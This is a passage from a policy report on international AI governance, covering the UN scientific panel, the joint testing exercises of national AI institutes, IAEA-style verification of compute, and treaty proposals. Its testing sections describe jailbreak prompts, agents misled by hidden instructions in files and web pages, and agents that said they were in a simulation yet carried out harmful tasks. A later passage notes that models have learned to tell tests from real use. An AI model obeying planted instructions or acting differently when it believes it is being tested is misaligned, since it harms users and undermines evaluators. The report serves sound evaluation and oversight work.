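At the launch in July, Guterres called the panel "the first global, fully independent scientific body" working to close the AI knowledge gap, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). The panel has a stronger claim to being global than to being the first fully independent body, because the Safety Report was already more than two years old and its writers also had full control of their text.

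| | UN Panel | Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | General Assembly resolution, open to review from September 2027 | Bletchley summit, 2023, initially for one year |
| Who writes | 40 members from 37 countries | More than 100 contributing experts |
| Who chooses them | The Secretary-General recommends, the Assembly appoints | The chair |
| Role of governments | They may nominate members, and they discuss the results | They nominate advisers, who comment on drafts |
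| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Emerging risks at the frontier of AI |
| Speed | First report about three months after the first meeting, then yearly | First version after six months, then yearly with shorter updates |
| Formal audience | The Dialogue and the General Assembly | None since the summits lost interest |

Neither document needs governments to approve its wording, so both appear far faster than the IPCC's reports. Pouget and colleagues proposed a slower UN report, written with governments, which would have been harder for those governments to disown. The UN Panel works nearly as fast as the Safety Report but without that advantage, though its co-chairs can brief the Assembly up to twice a year. They first did so on 19 June 2026, when the EU's delegation said in its *EU Statement* (2026) that it looked forward to the first report.

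The 2026 Safety Report dropped bias, privacy and the environment, all of which the UN Panel covers, but the two overlap heavily on the dangers of frontier AI. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the panel. The panel also cites the Safety Report on the evidence dilemma, developers' goodwill, and the difficulty of preventing misuse of open models. A minister who finds the same warning in both documents therefore can't count them as independent confirmations.

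The overlap also makes Bengio's main concerns harder to dismiss as the views of one man or of a few rich countries, though it does not prove them right. On the panel, he is one of 40 members, beside a co-chair who is a journalist, and he lacks the final say over the text that he has on the Safety Report. Scientists from China, Russia, Iran, Israel and the United States put their names to a broad consensus that included those concerns.

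## Joint testing by national AI institutes

The Safety Report and the UN Panel rely mostly on other people's test results. A few governments have hired staff to run tests themselves, in AI institutes like the one Britain set up in 2023. Since November 2024, ten members have cooperated in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Each institute tests models at home, under its own government, and the members try to agree on methods so that results from Singapore and London can be compared. The European Commission described the goal as "complementary testing among network members", which would let institutes divide the work and rely on one another's findings.

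Joint testing requires no treaty or international inspectors, but it depends on institutes getting the same result when they run the same test on the same model. In their first attempt, their results differed.

### From "safety" to "measurement"

US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which chaired it first. They planned to work on safety research and testing methods, agree on common ways to interpret test results, and include more countries.

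The Network's members have not announced a common budget. The launch fact sheet from NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute, mentions more than $11 million that governments and foundations had promised for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated sexual images and impersonation.

China does not belong to the Network. It endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign the later leaders' text in Seoul that led to the Network. As a result, Australian staff graded the Network's tests in Mandarin, and Canadian staff graded those in Cantonese.

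In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the Network's name and Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gave the official reason, a "re-focus" reflecting long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. This explains the new wording better than the removal of "safety". The Network was following two of its largest members, the British and American institutes, which had removed "safety" from their own names earlier that year to become the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

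The network's stated purpose also changed. In its founding mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) committed to helping governments understand the risks of advanced AI and to suggesting ways to minimise harm. The British announcement a year later focused on public trust, adoption and innovation. The tests have changed less than the stated purpose, and Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) were still examining how AI agents leak sensitive data during routine work.

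### Three institutes test one model

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint exercise in October and November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, on three public benchmarks. They knew the best models already scored too highly on at least two of these for the results to be very informative, but they wanted to study the testing process rather than the model.

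Their scores appear in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*:

| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, first result | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| School mathematics, after checking the code | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension (F1 score, out of 100) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

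On the mathematics test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore still scored 6.5 points below the United States. The teams exchanged code, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long a response it allowed. Once they had aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to within 0.2 points of the American one.

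The gap in reading comprehension came from how the institutes instructed the model, not from a bug. This benchmark includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to test whether a model will invent something. Britain and Singapore gave the model basic instructions, while the Americans had it reason first and spent extra time refining their instructions. The model scored more than nine points higher in the American test than in the British one. Both approaches are valid, but the British score is closer to what a casual user would see, and the American score is closer to what the model can do for someone who puts effort into instructing it. A government that wants to know whether a model could help a determined attacker needs the second kind of score, and needs to know which kind a foreign institute has sent.

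### Ten languages

In the second exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025, nine members tested whether models' safeguards work in languages other than English. Singapore led the work with Japan. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to two downloadable models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2. The languages were English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and "jailbreaking", in which a user tries to trick a model into ignoring its rules.

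On average, human graders found 85% of one model's responses acceptable and 74% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking. When Japan ran the jailbreaking prompts itself, they succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Privacy safeguards, however, were weaker in English than in several other languages.

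The institutes also tested whether a third AI model could do the grading, since human grading is slow and expensive. In six of the ten languages, its grades differed from the human graders' more than 5% of the time, and in Japanese they differed 18.9% of the time. In one set of Japanese results, human graders judged 81 of 400 responses unacceptable, and the AI grader accepted 40 of them. It never rejected a response that people had accepted, so all its errors made the tested model look safer than it was. Typically, it accepted answers that opened with a warning but then supplied the harmful content.

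Human graders also had difficulties. When asked how a "rogue agent" might disable copyright enforcement, a model gave similar answers in English and French, but only the French grader thought the detail usable. In Malay, translators had turned a request to "forge" handwriting into a more innocent request to "copy" it. Canada found that a prompt about reproducing *The Waste Land* was not a valid test under Canadian law, because T. S. Eliot's copyright there had expired in 2016. The graders could also see the AI grader's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree with it, so the true rate of disagreement could be higher.

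Britain led a separate cybersecurity strand, in which institutes agreed on instructions and software before testing began. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this saved much of the time that reconciling results had taken in November. The members added that nobody should read either set of tests as a judgement on whether a model was safe or fit for release.

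### Agents

The third exercise, from July 2025, was the largest and dealt with AI agents. Nine members again took part, according to *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which does not name the models.

Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents each faced 156 tasks in nine languages, using simulated tools so that they could do no real harm. In some tasks the user asked for something criminal. In others the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained hidden instructions to steal data or money. The remaining requests were innocent but easy to mishandle, such as a request to post a list of messages, one of which included a password.

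The better agent passed 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other passed 14% to 35%. These figures are not directly comparable with the chatbots' better results in the second exercise, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or couldn't operate the tools. The pass rate therefore mixes safety with competence, which can mislead, as in the Canadian team's Farsi tests. With innocent users, both agents did better in Farsi than in English, even under attack. The team concluded that the agents were too clumsy in Farsi to follow the attacker's instructions, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

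Two AI graders disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, far more often than in the chatbot tests. A few agents wrote that they were in a simulation, then carried out the harmful task while advising against doing such things in the real world.

Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the cybersecurity strand, using two other models. They gave the agents 119 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each, and changed one setting at a time to see which settings affected the scores. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect, and most settings made little difference. For example, doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), produced almost no extra successes.

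Faults in the test environment, such as missing files, may have been more serious. On the easier benchmark, they appeared in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. Seah and colleagues noted that this may have led them to underestimate what the models could do, which is worse than overestimating it in a test for dangerous abilities. Their report also contradicts itself about the effect of a higher "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random. According to the analysis, it hurts the model they call E and doesn't affect F, but the summary of findings reverses the two.

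### What the members now agree on

The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the principles that members had agreed on by February 2026. Evaluators should state in advance what they are testing for, publish enough for others to repeat the work, report their uncertainty, read the transcripts, and say whether they measured a model's best or ordinary performance. Most of these principles address a problem that one of the exercises had exposed.

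The Network finished its first guidance document in time for a meeting in Seoul that July. The document covers how to choose benchmarks, make settings and scoring comparable, draw out a model's full ability, and keep records. It is meant for independent evaluators as well as governments, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The members planned to turn to agents next.

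The institutes have not settled how much to share. Canada's institute argued for being open about methods but withholding material that could help an attacker, whether on biological, chemical or nuclear hazards, hacking or jailbreaks. This is sensible, but it makes comparison hardest for the dangers that worry governments most, while school mathematics is easy to test jointly because nobody minds if the questions leak.

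### How an institute gets hold of a model

The institutes could run most of these exercises without asking a company for access, because anyone can download Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. To test a model that its developer has not released, each institute has to negotiate access.

The American institute made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements provide for testing before and after release. Developers may also hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). These versions help examiners see what a model could do if someone got round its refusals.

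The Network has no power over companies, so a company that refuses to give an institute access breaks no Network rule. Britain faced this problem early, when most of the developers that had promised its institute access at Bletchley were slow to provide it and the government had no remedy to announce. An institute without access can test the product after its public release, with its safeguards on. If the company keeps the model for internal use, the institute may never see it. Only a government with legal power over the company can apply stronger pressure, and for most frontier developers that means the United States or China. The American institute's access does not extend to its partners, so Kenya's institute does not gain the right to examine an unreleased OpenAI model by belonging to the Network.

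AI institutes test what a developer submits and have no general right to see its other models, training records or security arrangements. An IAEA inspector, by contrast, enters a nuclear site under an agreement the state has made, and the plant's operator cannot simply turn the inspector away.

Outside evaluators have been asking for more than this. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter with over 100 signatories, appeared in September 2026 after the heads of several AI companies called for placing outside evaluators within their firms. It asked that these evaluators examine serious incidents and the companies' training and oversight practices as well as the models. It also asked that they have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depends on the findings. A government institute easily meets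 the financial conditions, but whether it can publish an unwelcome result depends on what it agreed to in exchange for access.

### Is this the most practical form of cooperation?

Joint testing has produced more concrete results than any summit declaration. Engineers from three continents found out why their test results differed and corrected them, and they produced translated tests, shared software and written guidance that other countries can use. More ambitious schemes also depend on this work. Trager and colleagues' plan to certify national regulators would fail quickly if two regulators could test the same model and disagree by nine points without knowing why. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which a group of governments and companies signed in Paris in November 2026, recognised the part the Network could play in making results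 comparable.

But the exercises have so far been only practice. None of the three reports describes a joint test of an unreleased model, and no member has committed to acting on another's result. Even if two institutes agreed on a score, they would have no common threshold to compare it with, because the ministers who promised one in Seoul never delivered it.

The Network also depends on each government's priorities, as US participation shows. The US institute chaired the Network and helped lead the first exercise. After the change of administration in January 2025, it contributed analysis to the cybersecurity strand of the second. It is not among the participants named in the third, although the testers used its version of one of the benchmarks. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

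The United States is still interested in testing and has expanded its access at home, from agreements with two companies to agreements with five. It remains a member of the Network but now takes a smaller part in the joint exercises. This is awkward for the other members, because they most need to compare their methods and results with those of the American institute, which has the widest formal access to American frontier models.

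## Inspection and verification on the model of the nuclear agency

In 2023, OpenAI's founders asked for an agency that could inspect AI systems. They had in mind the right of entry that IAEA inspectors have and the AI institutes lack. Judging whether governments could copy that right requires knowing what nuclear inspectors do and why states admit them.

### How nuclear safeguards work

Safeguards are the IAEA's system of accounts, seals, cameras and inspections for nuclear material. They apply most fully to countries that joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) without having nuclear weapons. Each of these countries makes an agreement with the IAEA that covers all the nuclear material on its territory. The process then runs as follows:

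1. The state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. It also hands over the design of each facility, so that inspectors can confirm that the building matches the drawings.
2. Plant operators record every delivery, shipment and loss. The state passes the figures to the IAEA, which compares them with reports from other states, since one country's export should appear as another's import.
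3. Inspectors put seals on containers and install cameras, so that on their next visit they can tell whether anyone has opened or moved something.
4. During visits they count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, measure radiation and take samples for a laboratory.
5. If the inspectors find a breach, the Director General informs the agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 states. The governors can demand that the state put things right, and they report the breach to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

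IAEA inspectors aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one bomb. This is about 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For material that could go almost directly into a weapon, they aim to detect the loss within about a month.

At the end of each accounting period they do a simple sum for every plant:

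material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material should match, but they never do exactly, because no measurement is perfect. In a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 1% comes to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Accounts alone cannot rule out a theft from a large plant, so inspectors also rely on seals, cameras and visits.

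The IAEA has been better at finding breaches than governments have been at responding to them. In 1992 laboratory samples showed that North Korea's account of its plutonium was wrong, and the IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council in 1993. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had warned other governments more than a decade earlier, but could not make them agree on an effective response.

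The five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) are largely exempt from inspection. They admit inspectors only to civilian sites that they choose to offer. The United States and China, which train most frontier AI models, have therefore never accepted for nuclear material the kind of inspection that an IAEA for AI would require of them.

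### The bargain, and how long it took

President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in 1953, and governments founded the IAEA in 1957. In its early years it inspected only particular reactors and shipments, usually because the supplier had made inspection a condition of the sale. The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. The agency's board of governors approved the model agreement for full safeguards in 1971, 14 years after the agency was founded.

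Even then, inspectors mostly looked where states told them to. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had been running a secret weapons programme, much of it at sites it had never declared. The IAEA responded in 1997, forty years after its founding, with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but only in states that accept it.

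Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons kept the access to peaceful nuclear technology they had under the agency's founding bargain, and the five nuclear powers added a promise to pursue disarmament. Sam Altman has suggested something like this offer of access for AI. In July 2026 he proposed an American-led forum that would provide AI to countries and companies "that participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

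That offer would probably attract states that have no AI industry of their own. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also cut off a customer who breaks the rules, which is hard to do with a reactor once it has been built. But a government that stays outside the forum can download capable models for free, while enriched uranium is not freely available. The offer also gives the United States and China little reason to join, because they already have the technology.

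### What an AI agency would count

The IAEA can account for plutonium and uranium because they are physical, scarce and measurable in kilograms. Most of what goes into an AI model has none of these properties. Data and algorithms can be copied without the original going missing.

Compute is different. In June 2025 a group of scientists who advise the Secretary-General set out the argument for counting it, in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. They gave five reasons:

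- Frontier AI cannot do without compute. The amount used in training had roughly doubled every six months for a decade.
- Large-scale training takes place in big clusters of chips in data centres, which are easier to detect than data or code.
- A supplier can refuse to sell someone a chip, so a rule about compute can be enforced as well as monitored.
- Outsiders can measure it, for example in operations per second.
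- Few companies have enough of it, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

The last of these, concentration, makes a scheme practical today because an agency could begin with a handful of factories and owners. It is also the least permanent, since several governments are paying for chip factories of their own. The scientists acknowledged that monitoring compute is contentious because chips can be withheld. Some countries already use export controls to keep chips from others, and a country denied chips may see an international register as a continuation of those controls.

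Proposals for inspecting compute rely on three main methods. The simplest is a chip registry, which would track each advanced chip from the factory to its current owner and location, much as the IAEA's accounts track nuclear material. The second is inspection, in which inspectors could visit data centres to confirm that the chips are where the registry lists them and to examine the operator's records. In the third, the chip itself or a device attached to it would measure what the chip is doing and send outsiders a report that its owner cannot easily falsify.

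The UN scientists also described a reporting system that could start before the hardware was ready. Developers would notify their government or an international body before training a very capable model. The company renting out the computers would confirm the notice before granting access, much as a bank checks a customer's identity before opening an account. Only large training runs would have to be reported. Governments could later turn the reporting duty into a licensing requirement similar to the one in Trager and colleagues' scheme.

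They judged this technically feasible but did not assess the politics. It works best where the developer and the owner of the computers are separate companies, because each then has a reason to keep proper records. A company that trains models in its own data centres would be checking itself, so a government or an international inspector would have to do the checking instead.

### A training run in numbers

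Suppose a treaty covers any model that takes 10^26 operations to train. One chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of a leading AI chip in 2023, but in practice it achieves only around 40% of that. The sum is:

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

A developer who wants to finish in 90 days needs about 32,000 chips. At 700 watts each, the chips use more than 20 megawatts before cooling, which makes the operation hard to overlook.

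Most proposals set the threshold much lower. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) collects thresholds from laws and from treaty proposals, including a draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, another by Tolga Bilge, and a plan from the campaign group PauseAI. Each threshold can be converted into a number of chips using the same assumptions as above.

| Threshold, in operations | Where it appears | Chips needed for a 90-day run |
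|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty | One chip could do it in 29 days |
| 10^23 | Bilge's draft treaty, lower limit | 32 |
| 10^24 | Trager and colleagues' example of a licence | 320 |
| 10^25 | The EU's AI Act; PauseAI's plan | 3,200 |
| 2.5 × 10^25 | Bilge's draft treaty, upper limit | 8,000 |
| 10^26 | President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked | 32,000 |

An inspectorate for the bottom row would watch a few dozen buildings. One for the top row would have to watch single computers in universities and small firms all over the world, which a registry of large data centres would not cover.

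The figures also go out of date, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a given model. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in the field, estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a model that once took 32,000 chips would take 11,400 after one year and 4,000 after two. After about 27 months, a developer could match the original model with less than 10^25 operations.

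Each halving could plausibly take anywhere from five to 14 months, so the number of chips after two years could be anywhere from about 1,200 to 9,800. Progress since 2023 may also have been faster than its earlier average.

If the compute used in the largest training runs doubles every six months, as the UN scientists found, the biggest run is 16 times larger after two years. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models, many of them ordinary by then. It also misses smaller models that are as capable as the ones it was written for.

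The computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls by two thirds a year, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays about the same, so nuclear inspectors do not have this problem. Miotti and Wasil's draft would require member states to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, suggested revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. No parliament could ratify amendments that quickly. A workable treaty would have to let a technical body change the threshold, so governments would be agreeing in advance to limits they had not seen.

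### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

An inspector who finds 25 kg of highly enriched uranium can weigh it and seal the container, but nobody can be sure that a model's weights haven't been copied elsewhere. Supporters of inspection reply that the agency should act earlier, while the developer still needs thousands of chips running for months to train a model, and that it should also check how well companies guard the finished weights. This is a good answer for models that do not exist yet, but it does nothing about weights that developers have already published.

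A more awkward difference is that inspectors cannot tell what AI chips are used for by counting them. Identical chips can train a model for drug research or one for cyberattacks. Nuclear technology also has peaceful and military uses, but inspectors can tell them apart by measuring how enriched the uranium is. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons usually need about 90%. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the industry in which an AI system is used, such as health care or the military, among the things that a scheme could verify. To check that, however, inspectors would need information about the work itself, which owners have the strongest reasons to protect.

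A model can also gain capability after its main training run, when developers train it further on particular tasks, connect it to other software, and let it use more compute on each answer. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should count any of this. An agency could include the later compute in its totals, but it would then have to monitor computers for as long as the model is in use, and those computers may be spread over many sites. It could instead test what the finished model can do, as the ministers in Seoul intended with their capability thresholds.

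Inspections can also expose secrets. Even the location or size of a data centre can reveal strategic information, and the UN scientists expected some governments to resist verification as a threat to their security or as interference in domestic affairs. The IAEA has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Under the Additional Protocol, a state can cover sensitive equipment during a visit as long as inspectors can still answer their question. This is harder to arrange for AI because the secret and the evidence are often in the same place. To find out what a model can do, an examiner has to run it, and running it uses the weights that the company fears losing.

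An AI treaty between states could still subject private companies to inspection, as nuclear safeguards do. Private companies operate many nuclear plants, and national laws require them to admit IAEA inspectors. This weakens a frequent objection to the IAEA model, which is that the agency deals with states while private companies own the frontier models.

These differences limit what an agency could learn from chips and electricity meters. It could find out that someone was training a very large model, and roughly how large, but it could not tell whether the model was dangerous. A treaty that restricts the size of models could rely on this evidence, but one that restricts dangerous models also needs reliable tests for danger.

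### Which methods are ready

The best recent overview of verification comes from the UN scientists, who consulted specialists in hardware, security and AI policy. Below is a rough summary of their assessment, with Scholefield and colleagues' account of the state of testing.

| Method | What it could show | How ready it was in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by developers, and audits by people | Who is training a large model, and whether they follow their own safety procedures | Usable, if the company gives access |
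| Records protected by cryptography | That nobody has changed the account of a training run | Suitable as a first step |
| Confidential computing | The result of an agreed test, with the model and the questions kept private | Some forms work on the newest chips, but may not withstand every state |
| Meters fitted to existing equipment | Energy use and the traffic between chips | Could be added to chips already in use, but shows nothing about the content of the work |
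| Checks built into new chips | In principle, any property of the computation | Years away, and experts disagree on whether it is possible |
| Data centres that rivals build and guard together | The results of very sensitive tests | A proposal |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Some of what a model can do | In use, but unable to certify that a model is safe |
| Study of a model's inner workings | What a model has learned and why it acts as it does | Too weak to prove anything to an outsider |

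Confidential computing is designed to let an examiner test a model while both sides keep their secrets. The developer supplies the model and the examiner supplies the test questions. Both sides read the program that will put the questions to the model. The program then runs in a protected part of the chip, and each side sees only the final score. Canada's AI institute had wanted to keep hazardous test material away from anyone who might misuse it. An institute could use this method to ask a model about biological weapons without showing the company its questions or obtaining the company's weights. The UN scientists warned that the protection was unlikely to withstand everything a determined state could do, so it suits a government and a friendly company better than two rival powers.

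Checks built into chips would suit rivals best, because they would not need an inspector that both trusted. The experts' views ranged from thinking that such checks could reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars to thinking that this was impossible. Even if the optimists are right, manufacturers would need several more years to replace enough of the world's chips, and engineers from both sides would have to satisfy themselves that the design had no backdoor.

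The UN scientists therefore recommended starting with methods that need no new chips, such as reports from developers and tamper-resistant records. This is sensible, but those methods work best among countries that already trust one another somewhat. The parts of verification that would matter most for a treaty between the United States and China are the least developed.

Even an agency with perfect records of every chip would depend on tests to decide which models to stop. The British institute has written that its evaluations cannot certify that a model is safe, and they have become less reliable as more models learned to tell a test from real use.

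Governments had not settled the question by the end of 2026. On 24 November, Guterres was still urging the Security Council to agree on common methods "to evaluate and verify risks", with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

### Two treaties built on thresholds

In March 2025, Scholefield and her colleagues published a proposal based on their review, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Two of them wrote on behalf of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on dangers to humanity. They thought national laws would not be enough, because chips come from a worldwide supply chain, damage crosses borders, and competing countries are tempted to neglect safety.

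The proposed treaty would set a compute threshold above which developers would have to submit to audits of the model, the security protecting it, and how the company is run. An international network of AI institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause in development if it found the risks unacceptable. The ban is conditional, since a company could build a model of any size if it passed the audits.

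Much of this could start soon, because auditors already know how to examine a company's security and management, and the Network exists. But each government would have to pass a law giving its institute power over domestic companies, and then agree to carry out a pause that foreign institutes had helped to decide. China would have to join the Network or accept the decisions of a body in which it had no say.

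The treaty also needs a rule for deciding when a risk is unacceptable, and this is where the immaturity of the tests matters most. The researcher Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, pointed out that a model that cannot answer hard questions about biology is probably no help to someone making a weapon, but that one that can answer them may not help either, because a novice needs more than answers. Righetti recommended working backwards from evidence that would convince a sceptical politician, such as a randomised trial of whether a model makes novices more capable.

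Miotti and Wasil would avoid the difficulty by requiring developers to produce positive evidence that a model is safe, rather than requiring regulators to show that it is dangerous. When tests are poor, almost no model will ever be paused if regulators carry the burden of proof, and few very capable models could go ahead if developers carry it. Other dangerous industries mostly put the burden on the maker, as with new medicines. However, a drug company can run a trial to settle the question of safety, and AI developers do not yet have an equivalent.

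Bilge's draft, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, is stricter and relies less on judgement. Only an internationally run Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models trained with more than 10^23 operations. The laboratory would also study how to make AI act as people intend. Nobody, including the laboratory, could develop models above 2.5 × 10^25 operations. Inspectors would have to check how large a training run was and who was carrying it out, which is much easier than checking whether the resulting model is safe.

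To enforce the lower limit, inspectors would need to watch many universities and small companies. The upper limit was out of date before any government could have negotiated it. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, which three AI institutes tested together in 2024 and which anyone can download. States would have to forbid companies to train models with as much computation as Meta had already used for a public one. Leading developers would have to give up their main line of business to an institution shared with their rivals.

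Governments are more likely to accept something like the conditional treaty, because it lets their companies continue, but its protection is only as good as its tests. Bilge's limits would hold even if the tests were worthless, but no government with a frontier company has shown any sign of accepting them.

### Who was still asking in 2026

Interest in outside control revived after the Hugging Face breach. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France convened it, and the speakers included Bengio, Altman and Dario Amodei. Amodei told members that poorly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, according to *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg.

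Bengio made the most demanding proposal of the three in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. He asked for licences for frontier AI like those in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, with compulsory liability insurance. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train, and again that it was safe to deploy. He also wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. He welcomed some leaders' support that week for the Call for Control.

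Bengio therefore agrees with Miotti and Wasil on the burden of proof. He did not propose an agency that would employ the experts or give them a right of entry. National regulators could issue the licences, as they do for medicines, and the international part might then look more like Trager and colleagues' certification scheme than the IAEA.

Altman still compares AI oversight to nuclear oversight, but he asks for less than he did in 2023, when he and his co-founders called for an inspectorate that could restrict a company's products. In New Delhi in February 2026, he said that the world "may need something like the IAEA" to coordinate AI internationally and that it should be able to respond quickly when circumstances change, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026). In May, OpenAI supported a global body led by the United States with China as a member, as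 The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) reported from Bloomberg. The forum Altman described in July would set standards and provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, which are the tasks of a standards organisation and a scientific panel rather than an inspectorate.

Altman restored part of it in September. OpenAI had just published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which calls for complementary national and international standards with the United States in the lead. At the Security Council, Altman asked for common ways of testing models and assessing risks, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. He also said that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it will stay under human control. Bengio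 would have independent experts judge that case. Without them, the company would decide whether its own argument is strong enough.

On 30 November Altman and Brockman went further, at least in principle, arguing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would be harder to verify than any compute threshold, since inspectors would have to compare a model's abilities with people's.

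The comparison with nuclear weapons also came up in the contest to succeed Guterres, who leaves office at the end of the year. Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga, was one of eight candidates in September. She told AFP that governments should regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons and that it was essential for the United States and China to reach an agreement, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). She admitted that the Security Council's paralysis was a problem but would not commit to changing which countries hold a veto. If an AI agency reported to the Council as the IAEA does, the United States and China could each veto any action against themselves.

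The same day, Guterres told reporters that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A company that stops training a model has no accepted way to prove it to its competitors, so each company has reason to suspect that the others are continuing.

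As of December 2026, no international agency has the power to inspect AI. Nobody keeps a worldwide register of advanced chips, and no global treaty lets inspectors enter data centres or examine models. The closest equivalent is the European Commission's power under the EU's AI Act to demand access to general-purpose models on the European market so that it can evaluate them.

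## Binding treaties

The only international treaty devoted to AI deals with human rights and does not provide for inspectors. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened this treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. More than two years later, it still had no legal force.

### How a treaty comes to bind

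The Council of Europe's ministers assigned a committee on AI to negotiate the convention, after preparatory work that ended in December 2021. The EU and eleven states from outside the organisation, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part, according to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers. The ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024.

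The first governments signed it in Vilnius on 5 September. By signing, a government supports the text and signals that it may join. Under the general law of treaties, it must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but it does not yet have to carry out the duties it sets out.

Those duties depend on ratification, which can take much longer than signing. The European Commission drafted a decision for the EU to conclude the convention (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265*, 2025). The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, 20 months after signing it (Council of Europe, 2026).

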